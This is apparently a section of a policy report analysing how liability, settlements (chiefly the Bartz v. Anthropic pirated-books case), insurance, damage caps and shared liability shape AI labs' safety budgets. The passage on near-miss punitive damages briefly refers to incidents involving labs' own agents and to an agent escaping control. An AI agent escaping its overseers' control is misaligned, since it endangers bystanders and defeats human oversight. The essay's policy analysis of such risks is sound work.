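Subsidiaries would probably protect a lab less than they protect a chemical company. A lab could set up a separate company to sell its riskiest agents, but those agents would still run on a model the parent had trained and perhaps operated on its own computers. Victims could sue the parent for its own actions, much as the Bestfoods ruling allows when a parent runs its subsidiary's polluting plant.

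A shortage of cash seems a more immediate danger to safety work than a desire to gamble. OpenAI expects $35 billion in revenue and a cash burn of $45 billion in 2026, which implies spending of about $80 billion. If three-quarters of this goes to computing contracts and other bills that it can't cancel, managers can cut only the remaining $20 billion. A settlement as large as Meta's, paid over three years, would cost $6 billion a year, which is 7.5 percent of total spending but 30 percent of what managers can cut.

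Much of that flexible part would be research, including safety research. This is an inference from the size of the labs' contracts, and no one has observed a lab cut research spending after losing a case. The lab could instead sell more shares or persuade its suppliers to wait. If it did have to make cuts, it could postpone a long-term safety project more easily than a model that customers were already waiting for.

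Contracts for computing power might protect some safety work, however. A lab has to pay for the capacity it has ordered even if it doesn't use it, so safety experiments that run on spare capacity cost almost nothing extra. New safety researchers, outside testers and university grants all require additional spending, which a lab could cut within months.

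## Anthropic and the pirated-books case

In July 2025 Anthropic told a federal judge that a copyright suit, Bartz v. Anthropic, could threaten its business. No other frontier lab has said this about a lawsuit, so the case is the closest thing to a test of how a lab behaves when it might owe more than it can pay. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, which it could afford. Fear of liability changed how the company obtained books, but there is little sign that the case moved money or staff into or out of safety work.

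### Seven million pirated books

Anthropic started in January 2021 and wanted books because they helped its models write well. It could have bought them, but Amodei preferred to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). Within weeks of the company's start, Ben Mann, another co-founder, downloaded Books3, the pirated collection that Meta also used. That June he downloaded at least five million copies of books from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen). In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror.

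The lawsuit later exposed employees' messages about this. When a co-founder found a copy of another pirate site, Z-Library, he told colleagues it had come "just in time", and one replied "zlibrary my beloved". Messages like these help show that the copying was willful, which allows the highest statutory damages.

Deven Desai, a professor at Georgia Tech, told Bloomberg Government that books cost about $20 on average and that Anthropic "should've just bought them". Seven million books at $20 would have cost $140 million, slightly more than the $124 million Anthropic raised in its first funding round. Buying them would have been cheaper than risking the eventual $1.5 billion bill if the chance of having to pay it was above about 9 percent. But a company a few months old could never have paid $1.5 billion, so its owners had little reason to worry about most of that sum. Not buying the books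 fits the behavior of a judgment-proof firm, but also that of any start-up in a hurry.

By early 2024 Anthropic had much more to lose, and it had become "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey sent an email or two to large publishers about licenses but let the conversations drop. His team instead spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

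The authors sued in August 2024, six months after Anthropic hired Turvey. By then the company had already taken its most expensive known precaution against copyright claims, because it expected legal trouble. It also kept the pirated files, and buying a book in 2024 did not reduce what it owed for copying the same book in 2021.

### How three authors came to represent a whole class

On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that using the authors' books to train models was fair use, an exception that lets people copy protected works for some purposes without permission. He ruled that scanning books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. He left the piracy and the resulting damages for a trial in December.

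On 17 July he certified a class of copyright owners whose books were in the LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror downloads. Three authors with a handful of books between them now represented perhaps millions of owners. JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* (2025) reports that he called the conduct "Napster-style downloading of millions of works" and refused to treat the size of the potential damages as a reason to deny a class action.

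A week later, Anthropic (2025) asked him to pause the case. It warned of "potentially business-threatening statutory damages" and described itself as the smallest of the many companies developing models with the same books. On 31 July it petitioned the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to review the class certification. The petition put the threat at hundreds of billions of dollars. Law360's *Anthropic Asks 9th Circ. To Review Authors' Class Cert* (2025) reports that Anthropic also said it was running at a loss and might be unable to post a bond during an appeal.

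These statements are biased evidence of what Anthropic's managers believed. To get a judge to pause a case, a company has to show that going ahead would do it irreparable harm, so Anthropic had every reason to make the danger sound as large as possible.

Others did agree that the pressure to settle was extreme. TechNet (2025), a technology trade group writing with several others, pointed out that the possible damages far exceeded the $206 billion tobacco settlement, without any proof of actual harm. It predicted that such cases would scare investors away from AI companies. Authors Alliance, whose members probably included some of the class, also supported the appeal. It argued that Anthropic would have to settle before a higher court could decide the legal questions, and that many authors disagreed with the three who represented them.

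On 11 August, Alsup refused to pause the case. Two weeks later the two sides signed a binding outline of a settlement, and the Ninth Circuit never ruled on the petition.

### What Anthropic might have owed

The potential damages depended on how many works qualified and how much a jury would award for each. Nobody knew either number in July. The table shows some combinations.

| Works | Damages per work | Total |
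| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 million | $150,000 | $1,050 billion |
| 5 million | $150,000 | $750 billion |
| 2 million | $750 | $1.5 billion |
| 482,460 | $150,000 | $72 billion |
| 482,460 | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| 482,460 | $750 | $0.36 billion |

The final list had 482,460 works, about 7 percent of the copies Anthropic had downloaded. Many of the files were duplicates, and a book qualified only if it had a standard book number and its owner had registered the copyright in time. Excluding duplicates and ineligible books cut the worst case from about $1 trillion to $72 billion. If a jury had found that Anthropic infringed innocently, the award could have been as low as $200 per work, or $96 million. If it had accepted the company's fair use defense, Anthropic would have owed nothing.

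Several people doubted at the time that the case would bankrupt Anthropic. *A copyright lawsuit over pirated books could result in 'business-ending' damages* (Nolan, 2025) cites Luke McDonagh, a law professor at the London School of Economics, who said that the company could easily pay a couple of billion dollars and that the Trump administration would be unlikely to let a ruling destroy an AI company. Judges dislike bankrupting large firms and often cut huge statutory awards. In 2019, for example, a jury ordered the internet provider Cox to pay music companies $1 billion, and an appeals court later threw out the award.

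Alsup seemed open to low damages. At a hearing on the settlement, he noted that Anthropic could have bought some of the books for $1 each and suggested that damages might have come to "$1 or $5 or $10", according to the plaintiffs' lawyers, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, in their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026).

Forecasters on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were also calm. In one small market, they put the chance that a court would order Anthropic to pay $1 billion or more at 22 percent, and in another they put the chance of bankruptcy at about 3 percent. But Anthropic was worth $100 billion, so if all the bankruptcy risk had come from this suit, its owners would have faced an expected loss of $3 billion, twice the cost of the settlement.

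A similar calculation explains why Anthropic might pay four times the $750 per work that courts most often award. Suppose its lawyers saw a 30 percent chance of owing nothing, a 60 percent chance of owing $750 per work and a 10 percent chance of owing $30,000 per work. The expected cost would be about $1.66 billion, with nearly nine-tenths of it coming from the 10 percent chance of owing $30,000 per work. Settling for $1.5 billion would cost slightly less and avoid the expense of a trial and years of appeals.

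### Paying $1.5 billion as investors supplied it

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion plus interest on the later installments, or about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees and expenses. It had also promised $3,000 for every work above 500,000, but the final list stayed below that threshold. Authors and publishers had claimed 91.3 percent of the works by April 2026, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín signed that order on 20 July. Alsup had retired by then, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

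Anthropic is paying the settlement in four parts. It paid $300 million in October 2025 and owed another $300 million within days of final approval. The last two payments, of $450 million each, were due by September 2026 and September 2027, but each is due earlier if the company completes a large enough funding round. The first such round happened by March 2026, so $750 million fell due soon after the July approval. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website lists the week of 23 November 2026 for the first checks to authors, which cover about 70 percent of each award. If the November share listing counts as the second round, the final payment is due within 30 days of it.

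This schedule protected the company's research budget. Anthropic would have to pay early only if it had just raised money from investors, and $450 million would be 3.5 percent of a round like the $13 billion one it announced in September 2025. If the company had been unable to raise money, it would have had until the fixed dates to pay.

Anthropic's growth then made the settlement look small. The table compares the full $1.5 billion with the company's finances when it settled and about a year later.

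| The settlement as a share of | September 2025 | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A year's revenue at the current rate | 30% | about 2% |
| Money available | 12% of the new $13 billion round | 0.6% of about $249 billion |
| Company's valuation | 0.8% of $183 billion | 0.1% of $1.5 trillion |

An award of the $72 billion maximum in 2025 would have equaled about two-fifths of Anthropic's value and several times its cash. By late 2026, Anthropic could have paid that amount from what it held. A lab can therefore become able to pay a judgment during a single lawsuit, so delay helps a fast-growing defendant even apart from the interest it saves.

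Some class members objected that $1.5 billion was too little to deter companies as valuable as Anthropic. The court overruled all the objections. A judge approving a settlement must decide whether it is fair to the class, given the risk of losing at trial, but does not have to decide whether it will change anyone's behavior.

### Where Anthropic's resources went

The settlement didn't require Anthropic to retrain or withdraw a model, which would probably have reduced its competitive capability far more than deleting the pirated files. The company agreed to destroy those files and all copies of them once no other legal duty required it to keep them. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*, Anthropic also stated that neither of the two pirated collections was in the training data of any model it had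 released commercially.

The case also did little to promote licensing. OpenAI had signed deals with publishers worth millions of dollars, partly to avoid lawsuits, while Anthropic had announced none by September 2025. Alsup's June ruling gave Anthropic even less reason to license books, since it could legally buy used copies and scan them.

Legal work did take up money and managers' time. The July 2025 request for a pause lists fifteen lawyers at four firms. If all fifteen had worked full time on the case for a year at $1,500 an hour, they would have cost about $45 million, or 3 percent of the settlement. Anthropic handed over more than two million pages, most in the six weeks after the class certification. Several co-founders testified under oath, as did the heads of technology, products and the first stage of training, all people a lab would much rather have working on its next model.

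Some evidence of secrecy exists about training data. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser say that Anthropic fought their discovery requests and revealed its use of LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror only shortly before the two sides argued over class certification. Alsup complained that the company resisted showing which copies it had used to train its models. Anthropic had also taken back a spreadsheet listing the mix of data behind several models. It had a commercial reason to withhold the spreadsheet, which would have interested rivals.

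We see no comparable retreat in Anthropic's safety research. On 27 August 2025, two days after Anthropic signed the outline of the settlement, it and OpenAI published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. A modest cut could have gone unnoticed, because there are no public figures for Anthropic's safety staff or budget before and after the case. But we would expect no obvious change after a debt that was for past conduct and that the company could pay.

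#### The decision to seek money from the Gulf

On 20 July 2025, three days after Alsup certified the class, Amodei told staff in a memo that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The company had earlier been reluctant to take money from autocratic governments. In the memo, which WIRED obtained, Amodei admitted the decision would probably enrich dictators and called this a "real downside". He wrote that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" in capital, and that the company could not run on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

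This looks like what happened at the firms Gormley and Matsa studied, which raised money from shareholders and grew after learning of a new legal risk. But the day before the certification, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was already discussing a funding round at a valuation that might exceed $100 billion. Amodei said he was raising money because of the cost of keeping up with rivals, and he sought many times the amount of the settlement, so a lab with no lawsuits would have had much the same reason to raise money.

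The lawsuit may still have played a part. The authors had asked for a class action in March, and Anthropic had known since June that it faced a trial over piracy. A company in that position would want more cash. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the suit made it accept investors it would otherwise have refused.

Investors kept backing Anthropic, despite TechNet's prediction that they would be frightened away. Its valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion in September, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund was among the investors. This was not a very hard test of the prediction, because Anthropic had agreed to settle about a week before it announced the September round, so investors did not have to value the company on the eve of a trial.

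### Whether the first lab to settle fell behind

By July 2025, authors had brought similar suits against OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and Anthropic had complained that other courts were treating its rivals more favorably. Its main example was Meta, which won a ruling from Vince Chhabria, a judge in Alsup's district, two days after Alsup's June ruling. Both cases involved many of the same pirated books. Chhabria reasoned that downloading the books could be lawful because Meta did it to train its models, while Alsup saw the piracy as a separate wrong.

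Chhabria's decision bound only the thirteen authors who had sued, because the court had not certified a class. He also said the authors lost partly because they offered too little evidence that Meta's models would hurt the market for their books, so better-prepared plaintiffs might win. He left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them.

This difference between the judges weakens the lesson for other labs. Meta's engineers had called LibGen "obviously pirated" in their own messages, and Meta had much more money but never publicly matched Anthropic's program of buying and scanning books. Anthropic took more care after 2024 and still paid $1.5 billion, while Meta won its first ruling. If a lab's liability depends mostly on which judge hears the case, the lab has less reason to spend money on being careful.

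OpenAI's position is less comfortable. A New York court combined a dozen suits by authors and news organizations against OpenAI and Microsoft, and they were still pending in November 2026. Two of the law firms that sued Anthropic also represent authors in those suits, and they already know how to compile a list of works from a pirate library. At Anthropic's price of about $3,000 per work, a class of 500,000 works would cost OpenAI $1.5 billion. OpenAI could easily pay that, but it has no guarantee of getting the same price.

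Anthropic's disadvantage was probably small. It paid $300 million in the first nine months after settling, about 6 percent of its annualized revenue as of September 2025, and most of the rest came due when it had far more money. The settlement also removed the risk of a $72 billion verdict before Anthropic sold shares to the public, while OpenAI is preparing its own share sale with the book claims unresolved.

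The settlement leaves Anthropic open to some further claims over books. Owners of 1,802 works opted out and can sue separately, which could cost the company at most $270 million at the willful rate. Class members also kept any claims about its models' outputs and about anything the company has done since 25 August 2025.

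## How insurance, damage caps and shared liability change the response

Insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's settlement with authors, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). If an insurer had covered the whole $1.5 billion, Anthropic would have paid a premium every year, and the insurer might have asked where Anthropic got its books. The same harm can therefore affect a lab's budget differently depending on who pays, when, and up to what limit. Governments can change all of these by requiring insurance, making rival labs share the cost, or raising or capping damages.

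### How premiums can reward precautions

Insurance replaces a rare, huge loss with a yearly cost. Suppose a lab has a 2 percent chance each year of an accident that does $2 billion of damage. An insurer that aims only to break even would charge $40 million a year to cover that risk. A precaution costing $12 million a year would halve the risk and so prevent $20 million of expected damage a year. The table shows when the lab would pay for the precaution.

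| Lab's position | What the precaution saves the lab each year | Does the lab buy it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uninsured, can pay $2 billion | $20 million | Yes |
| Uninsured, can lose only $0.5 billion | $5 million | No |
| Insured, with a fixed premium | 0 | No |
| Insured, with a premium that follows its risk | $20 million | Yes |

Economists call the problem in the third row moral hazard, or taking less care because someone else will pay for the damage. Compulsory insurance, in the last row, could solve the judgment-proof problem because even a lab with few assets would pay for the full risk through its premium.

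The insurer can influence the lab's decision even if it measures the risk imperfectly. In this example, the lab buys the precaution if its premium falls by more than $12 million, which is 60 percent of the true reduction in expected damage. But the insurer must be able to tell a careful lab from a careless one, and past claims won't help much because accidents would be rare. Six labs, each with a 2 percent yearly risk, would together have about one accident every eight years. The insurer would have to inspect each lab's tests and safeguards and know which ones prevent accidents.

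A lab that pays a predictable insurance premium has less reason to hoard cash or take big risks to avoid bankruptcy, so it can expand with more confidence. But if the premium rises with the number of users, each new user adds to the lab's costs.

### Insurers' retreat from AI

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance cover for new AI risks. Another person told the newspaper that the figure was much lower, according to Dey's summary for Reuters. Even $300 million is less than 2 percent of what Meta later agreed to pay the states. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, OpenAI's insurance broker, said the insurance industry lacked "enough capacity" for companies that make AI models.

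OpenAI had also considered insuring itself by setting aside investors' money, perhaps in a captive, an insurer owned by the firm it covers. A captive would keep some money available for claims and out of the computing budget. But it would give managers little new reason to be careful, because the lab's owners would bear the loss either way and no outsider would examine the lab's safety work.

Insurance for AI risks was still scarce in late 2026. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that specialist AI policies paid out at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. More than 60 American insurers had asked state regulators that year for permission to exclude AI from their ordinary business policies, and regulators had approved over 80 percent of these requests by April. Most existing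 policies still covered AI because their wording was broad, but exclusions could become normal at the next renewal. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through general liability and professional policies.

According to CSIS, insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the safeguards that customers describe exist. They also fear that a flaw in one popular model could cause thousands of claims at once. A fire insurer can pay for one burned house because most of its customers' houses don't burn down in the same year, but one AI lab's customers could all have the same accident. Excluding AI-related losses from policies won't remove every such claim. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) points out that an insurer may struggle to prove that AI was involved in a cyberattack.

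These exclusions mostly affect the businesses that buy AI models. A bank without cover for a chatbot's mistakes may delay buying one, or ask the lab to pay for any losses. Anthropic discloses uncapped indemnities in its prospectus, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without an upper limit. A lab that gives many customers these promises in effect insures them, and its exposure grows with its sales. In Tsoy's model, moving a loss from customers to the lab doesn't change safety spending. But when an insurer stops covering these losses, the lab and its customers together bear more of them, so safety should matter more to them if they keep using AI.

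### When insurance reduces harm

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked when insurance reduces accidents despite moral hazard. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but says the company did not fund the research. He sees little need for compulsory insurance against everyday errors, because customers already avoid unreliable products. He is more hopeful about insurance against catastrophes, where market pressure is weak.

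Trout had expected insurance to help mainly by making labs pay for harm they otherwise couldn't afford, but he concluded that this benefit was minor. Commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion for one company. In 2025, he thought a bill that large might bankrupt Anthropic or OpenAI, but both now hold several times as much. He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. He thinks insurance would help mainly because an outsider with its own money at stake, and no hope of winning the AI race, would examine the danger.

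This works best, he argues, when a specialized insurer covers a few large customers for large sums. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, because its policyholders own it and benefit directly when accidents become rarer. Liability should also be strict and clear. A liability insurer can save money by preventing accidents or by making them harder to prove, and some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who buried damaging information. Insurance could therefore make a lab more secretive, especially under negligence, where records of what managers knew matter most.

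Trout compares two possible insurance laws. The worse one would require many AI companies to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would sell cheap policies, exclude catastrophes if they could, and wait to learn the real risk from claims. The largest labs would use captives, which are insurers they own themselves. The better law would require only the frontier labs to buy $2 billion or more of cover against specific catastrophes, and would ban captives.

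Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars. They would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage labs to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and to threaten to make insurers pool the risk if the labs don't form one.

At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, about as much as Anthropic earned in a day in the third quarter of 2026. If the safest lab paid the lowest rate and the most dangerous lab the highest, the difference would be $80 million a year, far less than the $20 billion that a lab in the race example expected to lose to its rivals by delaying. An insurer would have more influence if it could refuse cover and the law barred uninsured labs from releasing models.

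Insurers may also misjudge the danger, though Trout found that they generally price risks well once they have thought about them, even with little data. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped with COVID-19, while business-interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout concedes that insurers may have to price AI risk by crude measures such as a company's size. Such premiums would discourage growth more than they would reward care.

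### What nuclear power does

US nuclear plants operate under compulsory insurance, shared liability and a cap on damages. In the 1950s, utilities did not want to build reactors without affordable insurance, which private insurers would not provide. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy insurance, limited what they could owe after an accident, and had the government cover part of the cost. In response, insurers pooled their money. Trout reports that the pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on its findings.

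Reactor owners have since taken over most of the government's share. They insure each reactor for $500 million. If an accident costs more than that, every owner can owe up to about $166 million for each reactor they own, wherever the accident happened. The total comes to about $16 billion. Owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more help.

When nuclear plant owners share the bill for accidents, each has a reason to worry about the others' plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and grade their plants. In 1987, regulators closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute pressed the utility's board, and its top executives left the next year. But the shared bill may have been only a small part of the motive,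 since the utilities also feared that another serious accident would turn the public against every reactor.

The institute keeps its inspection reports confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the nuclear regulator to withhold them from the public. Plant staff may be more honest with inspectors as a result, but neighbors can't check what the inspectors found. The cap also leaves the public with much of the risk from the worst accidents. Japan's government puts the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen (well over $100 billion).

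The Price-Anderson Act, which caps nuclear operators' liability for accidents, helped the nuclear industry grow, but operators still needed a license for every reactor. If Congress gave AI labs a similar cap without requiring licenses, it would remove some of the pressure from lawsuits without adding oversight to replace it.

### Making rival labs pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes something similar without a fixed cap. If a lab caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other frontier labs would have to cover the rest. Friedman bases this on the state funds that make insurance companies pay a failed insurer's claims.

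Suppose an accident does $1 trillion of harm, the lab responsible can pay only $250 billion, and a shared liability rule makes its three rivals split the remaining $750 billion equally. Lowering that lab's risk of such an accident by 0.1 percentage points would then save each rival $250 million in expected costs. If a lab had a safety tool that would lower the risk at all three of its rivals by that much, it would save $750 million in expected costs by giving the tool away. Under ordinary liability it would save nothing, so it might keep the tool to itself.

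The scheme does not directly change how careful a lab is with its own models. The lab responsible still loses at most $250 billion, so by the earlier formula it would spend only about $1.15 billion on precautions. Any further improvement would have to come from its rivals. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices, pay for outside audits or set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done.

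A lab might take more risks if it expected its rivals to help pay its liabilities. Friedman mainly proposes that rivals pay only after the lab has used up everything it has. He admits that this could destroy a lab on the verge of a safety breakthrough, or let a less scrupulous company buy its assets. He therefore also considers having rivals pay earlier, as loans to the lab.

The scheme could also be unfair to careful labs. Friedman wants each company's share to depend on how risky the company is, but he suggests estimating this from its computing power, AI revenue and model size. These mostly measure how big the company is. A careful lab with half of the industry's computing power could owe five times as much as a reckless one with a tenth of it. Such a formula would in effect tax growth, and a lab could lower its share by shrinking but not by testing more.

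Under shared liability, one lab's accident might also ruin several others. OpenAI, for example, could not pay a $250 billion share from the $130 billion it held in September 2026. Friedman also recognizes that the scheme has little effect if courts rarely hold the first lab liable.

Collusion is another danger. Labs that meet to discuss safety could also agree to release models more slowly, raise prices or impose requirements that small competitors can't afford. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. A broad exemption would make it harder to stop collusive agreements.

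Shared liability would probably make labs less secretive before an accident but more secretive after one. Beforehand, labs would want to find flaws in each other's models, and they might share test results that they now keep private. Afterward, those labs would be better off if the victims lost in court, so they would have a reason to withhold evidence about the accident's cause.

### Punitive damages for near misses

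The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another solution in 2024. He wants courts to award punitive damages when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have led to a catastrophe. The lab would then pay for the larger risk before a catastrophe could bankrupt it or kill the people who would sue.

Suppose a weakness in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the lab can lose only $250 billion, its expected liability is $25 million, which is $975 million less than the expected harm. The same weakness also has a 5 percent chance of causing a smaller accident that costs $100 million. Punitive damages of $19.5 billion for the smaller accident would make up the difference, because 5 percent of $19.5 billion is $975 million. A precaution that halved both risks would then reduce the lab's expected liability by about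 $500 million, instead of $15 million under ordinary damages.

American courts could not easily award these damages now, because Weil wants them awarded without proof of malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, and the punitive damages in the example are 195 times the compensation.

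A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If it believed the risk was 1 in 1,000, the award would rise from $19.5 billion to $195 billion. Experts disagree about these risks by far more than a factor of ten. A lab might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe, for example by blocking the specific action that caused the last accident.

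Near-miss damages would give labs a much stronger reason to hide incidents. OpenAI published 19 reports about its own agents when most of the incidents seemed to create little liability. If a jury could treat an escaped agent as a near catastrophe, each report might cost the lab billions. Weil's proposal would therefore need strong rules on reporting incidents, or lower damages for labs that report them promptly.

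The nuclear system does almost the opposite. It limits what operators owe after a huge accident and adds nothing for a near miss. Three Mile Island released little radiation, and insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Under Weil's rule, a jury could have added damages for the much larger release that might have happened. The utilities improved their safety practices afterwards without such an award, but they had a regulator that could close their plants.

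### The case for caps and the case against

*America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that fear of lawsuits pushes companies toward products that are easy to defend in court, even if better ones are possible. Nobody knows in advance how a court will divide blame among the lab that trained a model, the firm that adapted it and the business that used it. Large companies can afford lawyers to deal with this uncertainty, while small ones may leave the market. The institute credits part of the internet's growth to Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from most claims over what their users post.

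Small aircraft provide better evidence because researchers could measure accidents. American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 small and business planes in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and blamed lawsuits for much of the decline. In 1994 Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making small piston-engine planes in 1986, started again. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that once a plane passed the age limit, its chance of an accident fell by about 14 percent. Owners retired old planes, flew less at night and took more precautions, because they could no longer sue the manufacturer.

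Protecting manufacturers from liability can make users more careful, and this may also apply to a business that decides how much access to give an AI agent. But people who die in a pandemic that began with an AI system could not have chosen to avoid the risk, the way a pilot can by not flying at night.

A cap on damages directly weakens a lab's incentive to prevent accidents that hurt bystanders. In the basic example, a lab that could owe $100 billion spent $690 million on precautions. With a cap of $50 billion, it would spend about $350 million, and the risk of an accident would double to 1 percent.

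A cap on debts for past conduct can have the opposite effect. The firm with assets of 10 and a debt of 12 refused a worthwhile safety measure and took a bad gamble. If a court or legislature cut the debt to 8, the owners would have 2 left to protect. They would then choose the safety measure, which would raise that to 2.5, over the gamble, which would lower it to 1.2 on average. The plaintiffs would get 8 instead of 10, which is hard to justify if the firm could have paid more. But a lawmaker who worries that old copyright claims will use up a lab's safety budget could limit those claims without limiting liability for future accidents.

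### The bills that OpenAI and Anthropic support

OpenAI has backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect labs from liability for the worst accidents. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the bill covers accidents that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, including some that involve biological or nuclear weapons. Quartz (2026) reports that it applies to models trained with more than $100 million of computing power.

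A lab would lose this protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would also have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, though the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows that a lab could instead follow EU safety requirements or make a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI said this approach reduces the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

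Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Weil told Munis that it would give labs nearly complete protection in return for very little. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the law usually holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind. In April 2026, experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass.

The threshold would give a lab less reason to prevent larger accidents, since it could owe $900 million for an accident that did $900 million of damage but nothing for one that did $1.1 billion. The recklessness rule would also discourage testing, because recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk. In the earlier testing example, a lab still had a reason to look for flaws that were cheap to repair. If the bill protected it completely, damages would give it no reason to look for even those. The required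 reports might offset this if they had to describe specific tests, but Munis found that the bill had no means of enforcing the safety plan.

Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261. It would require labs to publish plans for public safety and child protection, would create a system for reporting incidents, and would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Each company's choice fits its own exposure, since bereaved families are suing OpenAI, not Anthropic. But SB 3444 would not help OpenAI with those suits, because each concerns far fewer than 100 people.

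Members of Congress have also proposed bills with opposite aims. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs and missing warnings. For future cases, it would settle the dispute in the San Francisco suits over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The R Street Institute objects that the bill's standards are so open-ended that developers would become too cautious.

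Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers make mistakes with the developers' tools. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its model's specifications and known weaknesses, and it would lose the protection if it behaved recklessly. The bill would reward labs for disclosing flaws and leave trained users responsible for checking the model's work. But it would do nothing for bystanders harmed by an agent when no professional is involved.

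### The EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a company sells it on a disk or runs it online. People who suffer death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property or loss of personal data can claim without proving carelessness, but they must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive also drops the 1985 rules' option for countries to cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical defects.

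The new rules make secrecy riskier for companies. If a company refuses a court order to hand over relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or its link to the harm when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. Companies can defend themselves by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may restrict this defense. The defense depends on what science could have found, so a lab gains little by not looking for a danger that others already know how to detect.

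The directive also holds manufacturers responsible for defects caused by later updates, or by a lack of necessary security updates, while the product remains under their control. This gives labs a reason to keep maintaining their models after release, which could take engineers away from building the next model.

The financial pressure may still be modest. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company can't use it to recover losses when an agent breaks into its computers. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or provide punitive damages. It also doesn't require labs to buy insurance, so victims of a catastrophe could find that the lab had too little money to pay them.
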